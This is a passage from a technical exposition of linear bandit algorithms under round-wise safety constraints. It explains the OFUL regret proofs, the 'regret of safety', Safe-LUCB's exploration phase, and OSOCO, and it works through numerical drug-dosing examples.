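The volume of an ellipsoid with fixed radius β is proportional to 1/√(det V_t). Playing an action with a large width therefore removes a large fraction of the volume, and the learner cannot do this often.

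To make this exact, multiply the identities for all T rounds. The product of the factors 1 + w_t(a_t)² equals det V_{T+1}/λ^d. If no action is longer than L, the eigenvalues of V_{T+1} add up to at most λd + TL². The determinant is the product of these d eigenvalues, and for a given sum it is largest when they are all equal. So the product of the factors is at most (1 + TL²/(λd))^d. Since z ≤ 2 ln(1 + z) for z between 0 and 1, taking logarithms gives

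sum over rounds of min(w_t(a_t)², 1) ≤ 2d ln(1 + TL²/(λd)).

With L = λ = 1, the right-hand side is at most about 2d ln T. In the example, the squared widths at the treatments played are 1, 0.82, 0.45 and 0.43, which add up to 2.70. The bound on this sum is 4 ln 3, or 4.39, after four rounds and only 52.5 after a million.

The last step turns a bound on the sum of squares into a bound on the sum. By Cauchy–Schwarz, T numbers add up to at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. If mean rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β_T is at least 1, the loss in round t is at most 2β_T · min(w_t(a_t), 1), and for L = λ = 1 it follows that

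R(T) ≤ 2β_T √(2dT ln(1 + T/d)).

The radius β_T is of order √(d log T), so regret is of order d√T log T. One factor of √d comes from the number of directions to explore, and the other from the size of the ellipsoid. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues state the theorem with a constant of 4, while this calculation gives 2√2.

For the two drugs and a million patients, the bound is about 22,700, an average loss of 0.023 per patient. With ten drugs and the same settings, it would be about 63,700. Neither bound depends on how many mixtures the doctor can choose from.

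A logarithmic bound also holds here if every suboptimal action that OFUL might play is worse than the best by at least Δ. Each nonzero loss is then at most its square divided by Δ, and the lemma bounds the sum of the squared losses. This gives regret of order d²(log T)²/Δ, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues improve to order (log²T + d log T + d² log log T)/Δ. The condition can hold for a finite set, or for a polytope, where the optimistic choice can always be a corner. A ball contains actions arbitrarily close to the best one, so no such Δ exists.

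### Widths at actions that the learner does not play

The elliptical potential lemma controls the width only at the action the learner plays in each round. Widths at other actions can stay large for the whole run.

Suppose the doctor gave only treatment A to a million patients. The unscaled width at A would fall to 0.001, and the squared widths at A would add up to 14.4, well within the limit of 52.5. The unscaled width at B would still be 1, because B contains none of drug 1, so the squared widths there would add up to a million.

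When reward is the only concern, OFUL does not need a precise reward estimate for every action. If the interval at B were wide enough to give B the largest index, OFUL would play B, and the interval would narrow. OFUL therefore leaves an interval wide only if its top is below the index of some other action.

A safety constraint removes this protection, since the learner must establish that an action is safe before playing it. The width must therefore be small at an action the learner has not yet been allowed to try. One way to ensure this for all actions at once is to make the smallest eigenvalue of V_t large, since w_t(a) is at most L divided by the square root of that eigenvalue. The proof by Amani and colleagues for safe linear bandits takes this approach. The elliptical potential lemma does not show that the smallest eigenvalue is large, because it only bounds the product of the eigenvalues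 from above. In the run of a million patients on treatment A, the smallest eigenvalue stays at 1.

### Earlier analyses and the lower bound

OFUL improved on a method that Auer had proposed for finitely many actions, which used least-squares estimates and confidence bounds. *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback* (Dani, Hayes and Kakade, 2008) extended that method to arbitrary compact action sets and proved a regret bound of order d√T (log T)^(3/2). Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis obtained the same rate with a version that does not require T to be known in advance.

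The newer bound is smaller by a factor of about √(log T), but the difference in practice is larger because of the constants in the radius. In a two-dimensional simulation with 10,000 rounds, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report that OFUL improved on the algorithm of Dani and colleagues by an order of magnitude. At the end of such a run, the older formula gives a radius of about 25.5, while the newer one gives about 1.6 if λ = S = 1. To guarantee a confidence width of at most 1 at an action of length 1, the learner needs about 650 plays in that direction with the older radius, but only two with the newer one.

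The factor of d in the regret cannot be improved in general. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis studied the unit sphere as the action set, with standard normal noise and θ drawn from a normal distribution whose coordinates each have variance 1/d. They proved that every algorithm has expected regret of at least 0.006 · d√T once T is at least d², so some θ must cause at least that much regret. The lower bound is only 12 for two dimensions and a million rounds, so it is useful mainly for showing how regret grows with d and T. Dani and colleagues had earlier given a lower bound of the same order for a product of circles, although their proof later needed a correction.

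A rough calculation explains the rate. If θ has length 1, the best action on the sphere points in the same direction as θ. Playing that action repeatedly gives almost no information about the d − 1 perpendicular directions. To explore them, the learner must tilt its actions by a small angle ε, which loses about ε²/2 per round. Over T rounds, the squared tilts add up to about Tε²/d in each perpendicular direction. The squared error in the estimate of θ is then about d/(Tε²) in each direction and d²/(Tε²) overall, and acting on that estimate loses about half the overall squared error per round. The two losses are equal when ε² = d/√T, which makes the total loss over T rounds about d√T.

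This rate is exact on the sphere, where Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis matched it without any logarithmic factor, using a policy that alternates between exploration and exploitation phases. The policy also works on other strongly convex sets, whose boundaries curve everywhere, but Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis note that separating exploration from exploitation this way may fail on a general compact set.

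Two further results concern action sets that change from round to round. *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) proves a lower bound of order √(dT) and an upper bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors. The smaller power of d is possible because the learner chooses from a finite number of actions in each round. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) shows that some of the logarithmic factors are unavoidable. With n actions per round, its lower bound is of order √(dT · log n · log(T/d)), for n up to 2^(d/2) and T large enough. So regret can grow like √(T log T) even when n and d are small constants, whereas MOSS removes the logarithm for a fixed finite set of arms.

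### Computing the optimistic choice

None of these bounds accounts for the time needed to find the optimistic action. OFUL can compute the index of each action in a short list, but maximising the index over an infinite set can be much harder. If θ were known, maximising ⟨a, θ⟩ over a d-dimensional cube would be trivial, since each coordinate could be set separately according to the sign of its weight. OFUL's index also contains the width β_t w_t(a), so the coordinates can no longer be set separately. The index is a convex function of a, so its maximum over the cube is at a corner, but with d = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ corners, and no simple rule identifies the best one.

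According to Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, Dani and colleagues discuss a variant of their algorithm that is easier to compute but has higher regret. One way to do this is to enclose the ellipsoid in a diamond-shaped region with 2d corners. The most favourable vector in the diamond is always at a corner, so the learner only has to solve 2d ordinary linear problems. But the diamond extends up to √d times further than the ellipsoid, which multiplies the regret bound by √d.

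Thompson sampling similarly accepts a weaker regret bound in exchange for less computation. Each round, it draws a random vector from a distribution centred near the estimate and plays the best action for that vector, which takes a single linear optimisation. According to Pacchiano and colleagues, the best available regret bounds for UCB methods are smaller than those for Thompson sampling by a factor of √d.

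Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reduce the computation by solving the hard problem less often. Their modified OFUL keeps the same optimistic vector until det V_t has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last update, where C is a constant chosen in advance. This raises the main term of the regret bound by a factor of only √(1 + C). With two drugs, a million patients and C = 1, the bound on the determinant allows at most 38 updates. In their simulation, the modified version had similar regret to the original and needed about 350 times less computation. Each update is still as hard as before, so the saving helps more with long runs than with high-dimensional action sets.

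## What goes wrong in the UCB proof when the safe actions are unknown?

Suppose the mean cost of an action is linear, like its mean reward, so c(a) = ⟨a, μ⟩ for an unknown vector μ. The regret proof for OFUL assumes that the learner could have chosen the best action. Under a round-wise constraint, this may be false because the learner may not yet have enough data to show that the best safe action is safe.

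### The provably safe set

The learner estimates μ in the same way as θ, using noisy cost readings instead of rewards. It measures reward and cost at the same actions, so the data matrix V_t and the unscaled width w_t(a) are the same for both. The radius β_t is also the same if the same bounds on noise and length apply to both. With high probability, μ lies in an ellipsoid around its estimate μ̂_t in every round.

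An action is provably safe if its cost is at most τ for every vector in this ellipsoid. The learner does not have to check infinitely many vectors. As Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, point out, the largest plausible cost of an action is its estimated cost plus its confidence width, so the condition is

⟨a, μ̂_t⟩ + β_t w_t(a) ≤ τ.

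The learner therefore uses the upper end of both intervals, which makes it optimistic about reward and cautious about cost. With τ = 0.4, a treatment with an estimated harm of 0.3 ± 0.15 is not provably safe, although its true harm could be as low as 0.15.

As long as the ellipsoid contains μ, every provably safe action is safe, so a learner that plays only these actions satisfies the round-wise constraint. But some safe actions are not provably safe, and the best safe action may be among them for the whole run. Suppose its cost is exactly τ, so the slack at the optimum is zero. The upper end of its cost interval is then at least τ, and the action passes the test only if the upper end equals τ exactly, which never happens in practice.

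This case is not unusual. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) observe in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* that the best safe action, if its reward is positive, always lies as far from zero in its direction as the constraint or the action set allows, because otherwise the learner could scale it up and earn more. The best safe action is therefore exactly at the constraint's limit unless the action set stops the scaling first.

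### Splitting each round's loss in two

Write U_t(a) = ⟨a, θ̂_t⟩ + β_t w_t(a) for the optimistic reward of an action. The most direct way to make UCB safe is to play the provably safe action a_t with the largest U_t. The loss in round t is then

r_best − r(a_t) = [U_t(a_t) − r(a_t)] + [r_best − U_t(a_t)].

The first bracket is the estimation term, the amount by which the learner overestimates the reward of the action it plays. It is at most 2β_t w_t(a_t), and the elliptical potential lemma bounds its sum over T rounds at order d√T log T. The safety constraint doesn't affect this bound, because the lemma holds for any sequence of actions.

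Without a constraint, the second bracket is never positive while the confidence intervals hold, because the best action's U_t is at least r_best and the learner chooses the action with the largest U_t. With the constraint, the learner chooses the largest U_t only among provably safe actions. If the best safe action is outside that set, U_t(a_t) may be smaller than r_best, which makes the second bracket a positive loss. Amani and colleagues call this loss the "regret of safety". *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) identifies the same step as the main challenge in proving a regret bound, although its constraint applies to the expected cost of a randomly chosen action.

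Moradipari and colleagues explain the difficulty geometrically. In early rounds, the provably safe actions are shorter vectors than the best safe action. The predicted reward of a short action can equal r_best only if the parameter used for the prediction is longer than the true θ, and the confidence ellipsoid may not contain a vector that long.

### The dose example

The regret of safety is sometimes harmless. For the doctor with a single drug, θ = 1, μ = 0.8 and τ = 0.4, the best safe dose is 0.5. If the doctor knows that benefit rises with the dose, the only uncertainty is how high the dose can safely go. When the upper bound on μ from the data is 0.9, the largest provably safe dose is 0.4/0.9, or 0.444. Its mean benefit is also 0.444, so the loss for that patient is 0.056.

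| Upper bound on μ | Largest provably safe dose | Loss per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.444 | 0.056 |
| 0.81 | 0.494 | 0.006 |
| 0.801 | 0.499 | 0.0006 |

The doctor also measures the harm from each dose, which lowers the upper bound and allows a larger dose for the next patient. The doctor knew from the start that μ is at most 1, so the dose is never below 0.4. Each patient therefore adds at least 0.4² = 0.16 to the data matrix (here a single number). After t patients, the upper bound on μ exceeds the true value by at most twice the width, or 2β/√(1 + 0.16t).

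In the two-drug example (noise of standard deviation 0.1, λ = S = 1 and δ = 0.05), β stays below 1.43 for a million patients. The upper bound is then sure to be within 0.1 of μ after about 5,100 patients, and within 0.01 after about 510,000. If the upper bound exceeds μ by e, the loss is 0.5e/(0.8 + e), which is at most 0.625e, so the loss per patient is at most about 4.5/√t.

Summing this as in the proof for UCB1 gives a total loss of at most 9√T, or 9,000 for a million patients. Always giving the original dose of 0.4 would lose 100,000. Regret grows only as √T even though the doctor never gives the best safe dose.

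The example works because the doctor has only one direction to explore. A dose of 0.444 is a scaled-down version of a dose of 0.5, so every result gives the doctor information about the larger dose, which is not yet allowed.

### Moving the best action towards the starting action

The same reasoning bounds the regret of safety in any number of dimensions. The best safe action a_best may not be provably safe, so the argument considers how far it must be moved towards the starting action to become provably safe. This requires the action set to contain the whole line segment between the two actions.

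Let a_0 be the starting action, with known cost c_0 and known reward r_0, and let m = τ − c_0 be the starting margin. Let w be the cost width at the optimum, meaning the confidence width for the difference in cost between a_best and a_0. (If a_0 is the zero action, this is the ordinary width at a_best.)

The true difference in cost is at most m, because a_best is safe. The estimate of this difference is at most w too high, and the upper end of the interval lies another w above the estimate. So the largest plausible difference is at most m + 2w. An action that goes only a fraction γ of the way from a_0 to a_best has a largest plausible cost of at most

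c_0 + γ(m + 2w),

and this is at most τ whenever γ ≤ m/(m + 2w). The learner can therefore keep a fraction of at least

margin / (margin + 2w)

of the move from the starting action to the optimum. With a margin of 0.2 and a width of 0.05, the fraction is 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. In the dose example, an estimate of 0.85 for μ with a width of 0.05 gives the upper bound of 0.9. The cost width at a dose of 0.5 is then 0.025, the margin from a dose of zero is 0.4, and the fraction is 0.4/0.45 = 0.889. This is 0.444 divided by 0.5, as it should be.

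Call the shortened action z. It is provably safe, so the learner's choice has an optimistic reward at least as large as that of z, which in turn is at least r(z). Rewards are linear, so r(z) is r_0 + γ(r_best − r_0). It follows that

regret of safety ≤ (r_best − r_0) · 2w/(m + 2w).

If the starting action has reward 0.3 and the best safe action has reward 0.9, moving two thirds of the way from the first to the second gives a reward of 0.7, so the regret of safety in that round is at most 0.2. Amani and colleagues make this argument with zero as the starting action, and Pacchiano and colleagues make it for any starting action of known cost.

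The width matters only in relation to the starting margin:

| Cost width w at the optimum | Fraction kept, starting margin 0.2 | Fraction kept, starting margin 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.005 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.0005 | 99.5% | 95% |

If the margin is ten times smaller, the width must also be ten times smaller to keep the same fraction. Since widths shrink as one over the square root of the amount of data, this takes about a hundred times as much data in the relevant direction.

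If w shrinks like 1/√t, the regret of safety adds up to order √T, as it did for the single drug. But w is the width at the optimum, and the elliptical potential lemma does not bound it when the learner plays other actions. Amani and colleagues note that it is hard to show directly that the widths shrink in every direction, because each action depends on the results of earlier ones. They solve this with a separate phase of random exploration, which adds regret that depends on the slack at the optimum.

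### How plain UCB can stall

The difficulty extends beyond the proof. Suppose a doctor can give drug A or drug B at any dose between 0 and 1, but never both, because they interact. The action set is two perpendicular segments that meet at zero, the starting action. Let the harm limit be τ = 0.1. A full dose of A has a benefit of 0.5 and no harm, and the doctor has already given it so often that its confidence widths are negligible. A full dose of B has a benefit of 0.6 and a harm of exactly 0.1, so it is the best safe action. The doctor has no data on B, so its estimated benefit and harm are both 0, and both confidence widths are 1 at a full dose.

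The largest plausible harm of a full dose of B is 1, so only a tenth of the dose is provably safe. The optimistic benefit of that tenth is 0.1 × (0 + 1) = 0.1. Drug A has an optimistic benefit of about 0.5, so UCB gives A. The doctor learns nothing about B from the result and faces the same choice with the next patient. UCB never tries B and loses 0.1 per patient, or 100,000 over a million patients.

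Without the constraint, a full dose of B would have an optimistic benefit of 1, and UCB would try it immediately. The constraint reduces both the dose and its exploration bonus to a tenth. A tenth of a dose would need a predicted benefit of 6 per unit to match the best safe action's 0.6, but the largest plausible value is 1.

Running more rounds does not help either. The radius β_t grows slowly with the number of rounds, and the widths at B grow with it. But if both widths double, the provably safe dose halves and the bonus per unit doubles, so the optimistic benefit stays at 0.1.

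The estimation term is close to zero because the doctor knows the benefit of A almost exactly, so the entire loss of 0.1 is regret of safety. The shrinking calculation is still correct, but with a margin of 0.1 and a width of 1, it guarantees a fraction of only 0.1/2.1, or about 5%, and the width never falls.

Yet the problem is not hard. Five sixths of a full dose of B has as much benefit as a full dose of A, and the shrinking calculation guarantees that this dose is provably safe when the cost width is at most 0.01. Suppose the radius stays at 1 and the doctor always gives the largest provably safe dose of B, which rises as the harm readings come in. By a rough calculation, the dose reaches five sixths within about 22,000 patients, at a total loss of about 4,600. Plain UCB loses as much in 46,000 patients, and its loss keeps growing. A remedy therefore has to make the learner try B while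 B's provably safe dose still looks worse than A.

The stall depends on the numbers and the shape of the action set. With τ = 0.6, the provably safe dose of B would have an optimistic benefit of 0.6, and UCB would try it. If the drugs did not interact, the doctor could also give mixtures such as 0.9 of A with about 0.1 of B. This mixture has an optimistic benefit of about 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, more than that of A alone, so UCB would choose a mixture like it and learn about B.

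The closest published evidence is a simulation by Amani and colleagues, in which their algorithm had a significantly worse order of regret on one instance without its exploration phase. Hutchinson and colleagues describe the general problem as choosing a direction while uncertain about both the reward in each direction and how far the learner can safely go. For drug B, the safe limit could be anywhere between a tenth of a dose and a full dose. A confidence interval for the reward alone does not measure what the learner would gain from finding that limit.

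### Why the learner needs a starting action

All of this assumes that the learner knows at least one safe action at the start. Suppose instead that the doctor has two treatments, one with harm 0 and the other with harm 1, and doesn't know which is which. Any rule for treating the first patient picks at least one of the treatments with probability 1/2 or more. If that treatment is the harmful one, the doctor breaks the constraint in round 1 with probability at least 1/2, so no algorithm can guarantee safety with probability 0.95.

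*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints in Non-Convex Feature Spaces* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a corresponding theorem by Shi and colleagues for reinforcement learning, where an action also affects the next state. According to the theorem, a learner that must satisfy a constraint at every step can achieve sublinear regret only if it knows at least one safe action in every state.

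The learner does not need to know exactly how safe the starting action is. Pacchiano and colleagues show that it can begin by repeating the starting action until it has adequate estimates of the starting margin and of the reward r_0. The regret from this phase is at most of order

log(T/δ) · max((1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0)², 1/(1 − r_0)).

With r_0 = 0.5, the second factor is 50 for a starting margin of 0.1 and 5,000 for a margin of 0.01. The length of the phase grows only logarithmically with T, but a small margin makes the phase long.

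The margin must be positive. If the starting action costs exactly τ, the fraction margin/(margin + 2w) is zero, and the learner has no guarantee that it can move at all in a direction where the cost is uncertain. The starting action's cost matters only through the margin. Roknilamouki and colleagues note that a problem with starting cost c_0 and threshold τ is equivalent, after a shift, to one with starting cost zero and threshold τ − c_0.

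A safe action is also not enough if it is uninformative. In the linear model, a dose of zero is certainly safe, but its measured harm is pure noise, so giving it to more patients reveals nothing about μ. The doctor also needs small positive doses that a prior limit on μ guarantees are safe. With several drugs, if the length of μ is known to be at most S, then every action of length at most τ/S is safe.

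### Unrelated arms and star-shaped sets

With finitely many unrelated arms, even a starting arm is not enough. Pacchiano and colleagues observe that playing it gives no information about the cost of any other arm, so learning another arm's cost requires playing that arm, which may break the constraint.

Comparing two problems shows how much regret this causes. The starting arm has reward 0.5 and cost 0, and the threshold is 0.4. A second arm has reward 1, and its cost is 0 in Problem 1 and 1 in Problem 2. The learner's data have the same distribution in both problems until it plays the second arm, so the probability that it ever does so is also the same. In Problem 2 this probability can be at most δ, since a single play breaks the constraint. In Problem 1 the learner therefore plays only the starting arm with probability at least 1 − δ, losing 0.5 in every round. Its expected regret is at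 least 0.5(1 − δ)T, or 475,000 for a million rounds with δ = 0.05.

The argument applies to every algorithm, so it excludes a better rule, which the drug B example does not. It also covers the news site with ten headlines, if a headline can do harm. Showing a possibly harmful headline to only a tenth of visitors helps if the constraint limits only the expected harm of a random choice, but not under the round-wise constraint, because each of those visitors still sees the whole headline.

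A drug is different because a tenth of a dose is a separate, less harmful action that gives information about the full dose. Star-shaped sets generalise this property. Such a set contains the line segment from the starting action to each of its members, so the learner can try a small step in any available direction. Pacchiano and colleagues assume this shape for their regret bound. Every convex set that contains the starting action is star-shaped around it. The two segments for drugs A and B are also star-shaped around it, although together they do not form a convex set.

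The segments in a star-shaped set also let the learner play a slightly shortened version of the best safe action and lose little. This matters when the best safe action has a cost of exactly τ, because the learner can never prove that it is safe, even if related actions allow its cost to be estimated without trying it. If that action is an isolated point, there may be nothing close by to play instead, and the loss per round then stays above some fixed amount.

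Some real action sets are not star-shaped. Roknilamouki and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that approaches an intersection as another car comes towards it. The self-driving car can drive slowly and let the other car pass, or accelerate hard and go first, but anything in between risks a collision, so no path of safe actions connects the two options.

They replace the star shape with two local conditions. First, the set must contain all actions within a small distance of the starting action (or all those in the plane to which their model confines the actions). The learner can use these to learn the cost in every direction, and so establish that accelerating hard is safe without trying the dangerous actions in between. Second, for any action whose cost is close to the threshold, the set must contain the nearby part of the segment that leads back towards the starting action.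 The learner can then shorten the best safe action a little, which is all the shrinking calculation requires once the cost width is small.

A star shape is therefore sufficient but not necessary. It also does not guarantee the local conditions, since the two segments for drugs A and B are star-shaped but do not contain every action within a small distance of zero.

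## When does staying safe raise regret from T^(1/2) to T^(2/3)?

Plain UCB can stall under a safety constraint because it never collects the data that would show a better action to be safe. The simplest remedy is to explore before optimising, as Amani and colleagues did with Safe-LUCB (safe linear UCB). Moradipari and colleagues believe this was the first algorithm with a proven regret bound under a constraint that must hold in every round. The bound is of order √T if the constraint is slack at the optimal action and the learner knows by how much, and of order T^(2/3) otherwise.

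In Safe-LUCB's model, one unknown vector θ determines both reward and cost. An action a has mean reward ⟨a, θ⟩ and mean cost ⟨Ba, θ⟩, where B is a known matrix. In a power grid, for example, θ could describe how customers respond to prices and B the layout of the lines. The learner observes noisy rewards but not costs.

The starting action is zero, where the constrained quantity is also zero, so the starting margin is the whole threshold τ. The action set must be convex and contain zero in its interior, which lets the learner take a small step in any direction. For example, a doctor might adjust two drugs up or down from their current doses.

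### Exploring first, then optimising

Safe-LUCB plays random actions for its first T' rounds, drawn from a small region that is certain to be safe. If the learner knows that θ has length at most S, this region consists of the actions a for which Ba has length at most τ/S.

From round T' + 1, Safe-LUCB plays the provably safe action with the highest optimistic reward, as plain safe UCB does, but it already has some information about every direction.

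The random phase gives a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix, which the elliptical potential lemma does not provide. Let v be the smallest variance of the random actions in any direction. Amani and colleagues show that, with high probability, this eigenvalue is at least λ + vT'/2 once T' exceeds a fixed multiple of log(d/δ). Later rounds cannot decrease it, so the bound holds for the rest of the run, even if the learner then plays the same action every time.

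### Where the exponent comes from

For simplicity, suppose that no action is longer than 1 and that multiplying by B never lengthens a vector. The cost width at any action is then at most β_T divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue, or about β_T √(2/(vT')). With a starting margin of τ and a width of w, the regret of safety is at most 2w/τ per round, because mean rewards lie between −1 and 1. The exploratory rounds lose at most 2 each. Apart from the usual estimation term of order √T, total regret is therefore at most about

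2T' + 2√2 β_T T / (τ√(vT')).

A longer exploration phase increases the first term and reduces the second. If T' grows like T^p, the terms grow like T^p and T^(1 − p/2), which both equal T^(2/3) when p = 2/3. The explore-first plan for ordinary bandits has the same rate for the same reason, although its exploration reduces errors about which action is best, while Safe-LUCB's reduces errors about which actions are safe.

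Suppose the doctor has a million patients and a harm limit of τ = 0.4, and the noise and other settings are the same as in the earlier two-drug example, so β_T is about 1.57. The exploratory adjustments have length 0.4 and a random direction, so v = 0.4²/2 = 0.08.

| Exploratory rounds T' | Bound on exploration loss | Bound on regret of safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 551,000 | 561,000 |
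| 45,800 | 91,600 | 175,000 | 267,000 |
| 200,000 | 400,000 | 70,000 | 470,000 |

The middle row uses the value Amani and colleagues recommend, T' = (β_T T / (τ√(2v)))^(2/3). Adding the estimation term gives a bound of about 281,000, compared with 22,700 for OFUL on the same problem without a constraint. If the best safe adjustment has a benefit below 0.28, the doctor could match this guarantee by never changing the doses. The bound becomes useful only for longer runs or larger benefits.

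### How slack at the optimum helps

Safety adds no further regret once the best safe action is provably safe. Suppose its true cost is s below the threshold. The upper end of its cost interval is at most two widths above its true cost, so the action passes the test once the width is at most s/2.

This requires a fixed precision, however long the run is. Combined with the bound on the eigenvalue, it gives an exploration phase of about

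T' = 8β_T² / (v s²)

rounds. Since β_T² grows like log T, so does T', and the √T estimation term dominates the regret of a long run. Amani and colleagues add that intersecting all the confidence ellipsoids so far would even make T' independent of T, because the best action could never drop out of the provably safe set again. The order of the total regret would stay the same.

In the doctor's example the bounds are as follows.

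| Slack at the optimum | Exploratory rounds | Bound on total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,500 | 21,900 |
| 0.2 | 6,100 | 29,600 |
| 0.1 | 24,600 | 64,700 |
| 0.05 | 98,600 | 210,000 |
| 0 | 45,800 | 281,000 |

With a slack of 0.4, safety adds almost nothing to the bound for OFUL. With a slack of 0.02, the doctor would need about 616,000 exploratory rounds under the formula and would do better to plan for zero slack. The two plans have equal bounds at a slack of about 0.043. This threshold shrinks roughly like T^(−1/3), so for any fixed T, the √T guarantee is worse than the T^(2/3) one on some problems with positive slack.

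When the constraint matters, the best action usually has zero slack. Slack is more natural when the constraint is a minimum reward, because the best action exceeds the minimum whenever the minimum is below the highest reward. For this kind of constraint, *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* proves regret of order √T log T for an algorithm that explores with random safe actions throughout the run, so forced exploration is compatible with the square-root rate up to a log factor.

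Amani and colleagues also extend Safe-LUCB to finite lists of actions that change from round to round. This extension requires positive slack in every round, because a finite list may not contain a slightly shortened version of the best action.

### Estimating the slack

The learner must know the slack, or a positive lower bound on it, to choose the shorter exploration phase. Overestimating the slack would end exploration too early and invalidate the regret bound, but Safe-LUCB would remain safe because it still plays only provably safe actions after exploring.

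GSLUCB (generalised Safe-LUCB) estimates the slack during the exploration phase. After each round, it computes a lower confidence bound on the slack and the phase length that this bound would require, and it stops exploring once it has played that many rounds. If the bound never becomes large enough to end exploration early, GSLUCB explores for as long as Safe-LUCB would with zero slack.

The lower confidence bound has to hold for every θ in the ellipsoid, and each θ has its own safe set and its own best action. Amani and colleagues call this bound challenging to compute in general and compute it only for finite lists of actions. They tested GSLUCB on 20 random problems in four dimensions, each with 15 actions and positive slack. Its regret was much lower than that of Safe-LUCB with the zero-slack phase and appeared to approach that of Safe-LUCB with known slack. They call GSLUCB a heuristic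 and give no separate regret analysis, so its only guarantee is the T^(2/3) bound.

In the simulation where Safe-LUCB had a worse order of regret without its exploration phase, the actions formed a square with coordinates between −1 and 1. The learner minimised a loss of 0.9x₁ + 0.044x₂ over 100,000 rounds, and the best action was (−1, −1). After 1,054 exploratory rounds, the provably safe set contained this action. When the algorithm skipped the exploration phase, the set still excluded it after 50,000 rounds.

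The best action in this problem is far below the safety limit. From the published parameters, its cost is about −2.26 and the threshold is 0.9, so the slack is about 3.16. The learner still fails to establish that this action is safe. A likely reason is that the loss depends almost entirely on the first unknown number, while the cost of the best action depends about equally on both. Data good enough to predict the losses of the actions played may therefore be of little use for estimating that cost. Amani and colleagues chose this single problem as an illustration, so it shows that skipping exploration can fail but not how often it does.

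### When the method caused the slower rate

The same exponent appeared in online convex optimisation, where an opponent chooses a new convex loss function each round and the learner sees it only after acting. Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best fixed safe action in hindsight. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2022) added linear constraints with unknown coefficients. Unlike in the Safe-LUCB model, the learner receives noisy measurements of the constraint values for each action it plays.

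Their algorithm, SO-PGD (safe online projected gradient descent), spends the first T^(2/3) rounds making small random changes to a known safe action. It uses the readings to compute a provably safe set, which it keeps for the rest of the run. In each later round, it takes a gradient descent step on the latest loss function and, if the step leaves the set, moves to the nearest point inside. The gradient steps add regret of order √T. Exploration and the difference between the provably safe set and the true one each add regret of order T^(2/3).

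Chaudhary and Kalathil point out that assuming the slack is known isn't meaningful when losses vary arbitrarily, because the best fixed action depends on loss functions the opponent has not yet chosen. They left open whether a better rate is possible without extra assumptions. In the simulations in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (2021), the preprint of the same work, SO-PGD's regret divided by t^(2/3) settled near 20 for one family of losses and near 4 for another. This confirms that SO-PGD's regret grows at that rate on those problems, but another algorithm could still do better.

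*Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) presents such an algorithm, called OSOCO (optimistically safe online convex optimisation). Under the same assumptions, its regret is of order √T, and with high probability it violates no constraint in any round. It has no separate exploration phase. In each round, it picks a target from the actions that could still be safe, meaning those for which the lower end of the cost interval is at or below the limit. It then scales the target towards zero until the result is provably safe, and plays that action.

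To see why this works, take a single constraint with limit b and a safe starting action at zero. Let w be the cost width at the target. The lower end of the target's cost interval is at most b, so the upper end is at most b + 2w. As in the earlier shrinking calculation, OSOCO therefore keeps a fraction γ of at least b/(b + 2w). Rearranging gives

1 − γ ≤ 2γw / b.

Widths scale with the length of an action, so γw is the cost width at the action the learner plays. For example, if b = 0.4 and w = 0.1, the learner keeps at least two thirds of the target. If it keeps exactly two thirds, the cost width at the action it plays is about 0.067, and the fraction it gives up is 2 × 0.067/0.4, or about one third.

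Safety can therefore add much regret in a round only if the learner is still uncertain about the cost of the action it plays, and playing that action reduces the uncertainty. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the confidence widths at the played actions, so the total loss from shortening is of order d√T/b. SO-PGD's analysis needs small widths at actions the learner hasn't played, so the algorithm uses T^(2/3) exploratory rounds to get them.

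The remaining regret comes from choosing the targets. The set of possibly safe actions changes as data arrive and need not be convex, so OSOCO works in phases. In each phase it fixes the set and runs an online optimisation method on it, restarting when the determinant of the data matrix has doubled. There are at most about 2d log T phases, so the restarts add only logarithmic factors in T. The basic version requires a lot of computation. A faster version solves 2d convex problems per round, with regret of order d^(3/2)√T.

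In simulations on a small example, averaged over 30 trials, OSOCO had lower regret than SO-PGD. A method that allows constraint violations had the lowest regret, but its violations were sizeable.

### When the problem itself is harder

OSOCO's argument doesn't apply to the Safe-LUCB model, where the cost of an action a is ⟨Ba, θ⟩ and its cost width is therefore β_t w_t(Ba). Playing a shrinks the width at a but may leave the width at Ba unchanged.

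Suppose the doctor knows that one unit of drug 1 does as much harm as one unit of drug 2 does good, and that drug 2 is harmless. An adjustment (x₁, x₂) then has a benefit of θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and a harm of θ₂x₁. If the doctor adjusts only drug 1, the doctor learns θ₁ but nothing about θ₂, no matter how many patients are treated. To find out how much of drug 1 is safe, the doctor has to adjust drug 2.

Amani and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could improve on T^(2/3) when the slack is zero, and nobody seems to have published a matching lower bound for their model. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) adapts another algorithm to the model and matches the √T rate for positive slack, but does not discuss zero slack. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) proves a lower bound of order √T for hard constraints, but in a different model with finitely many arms.

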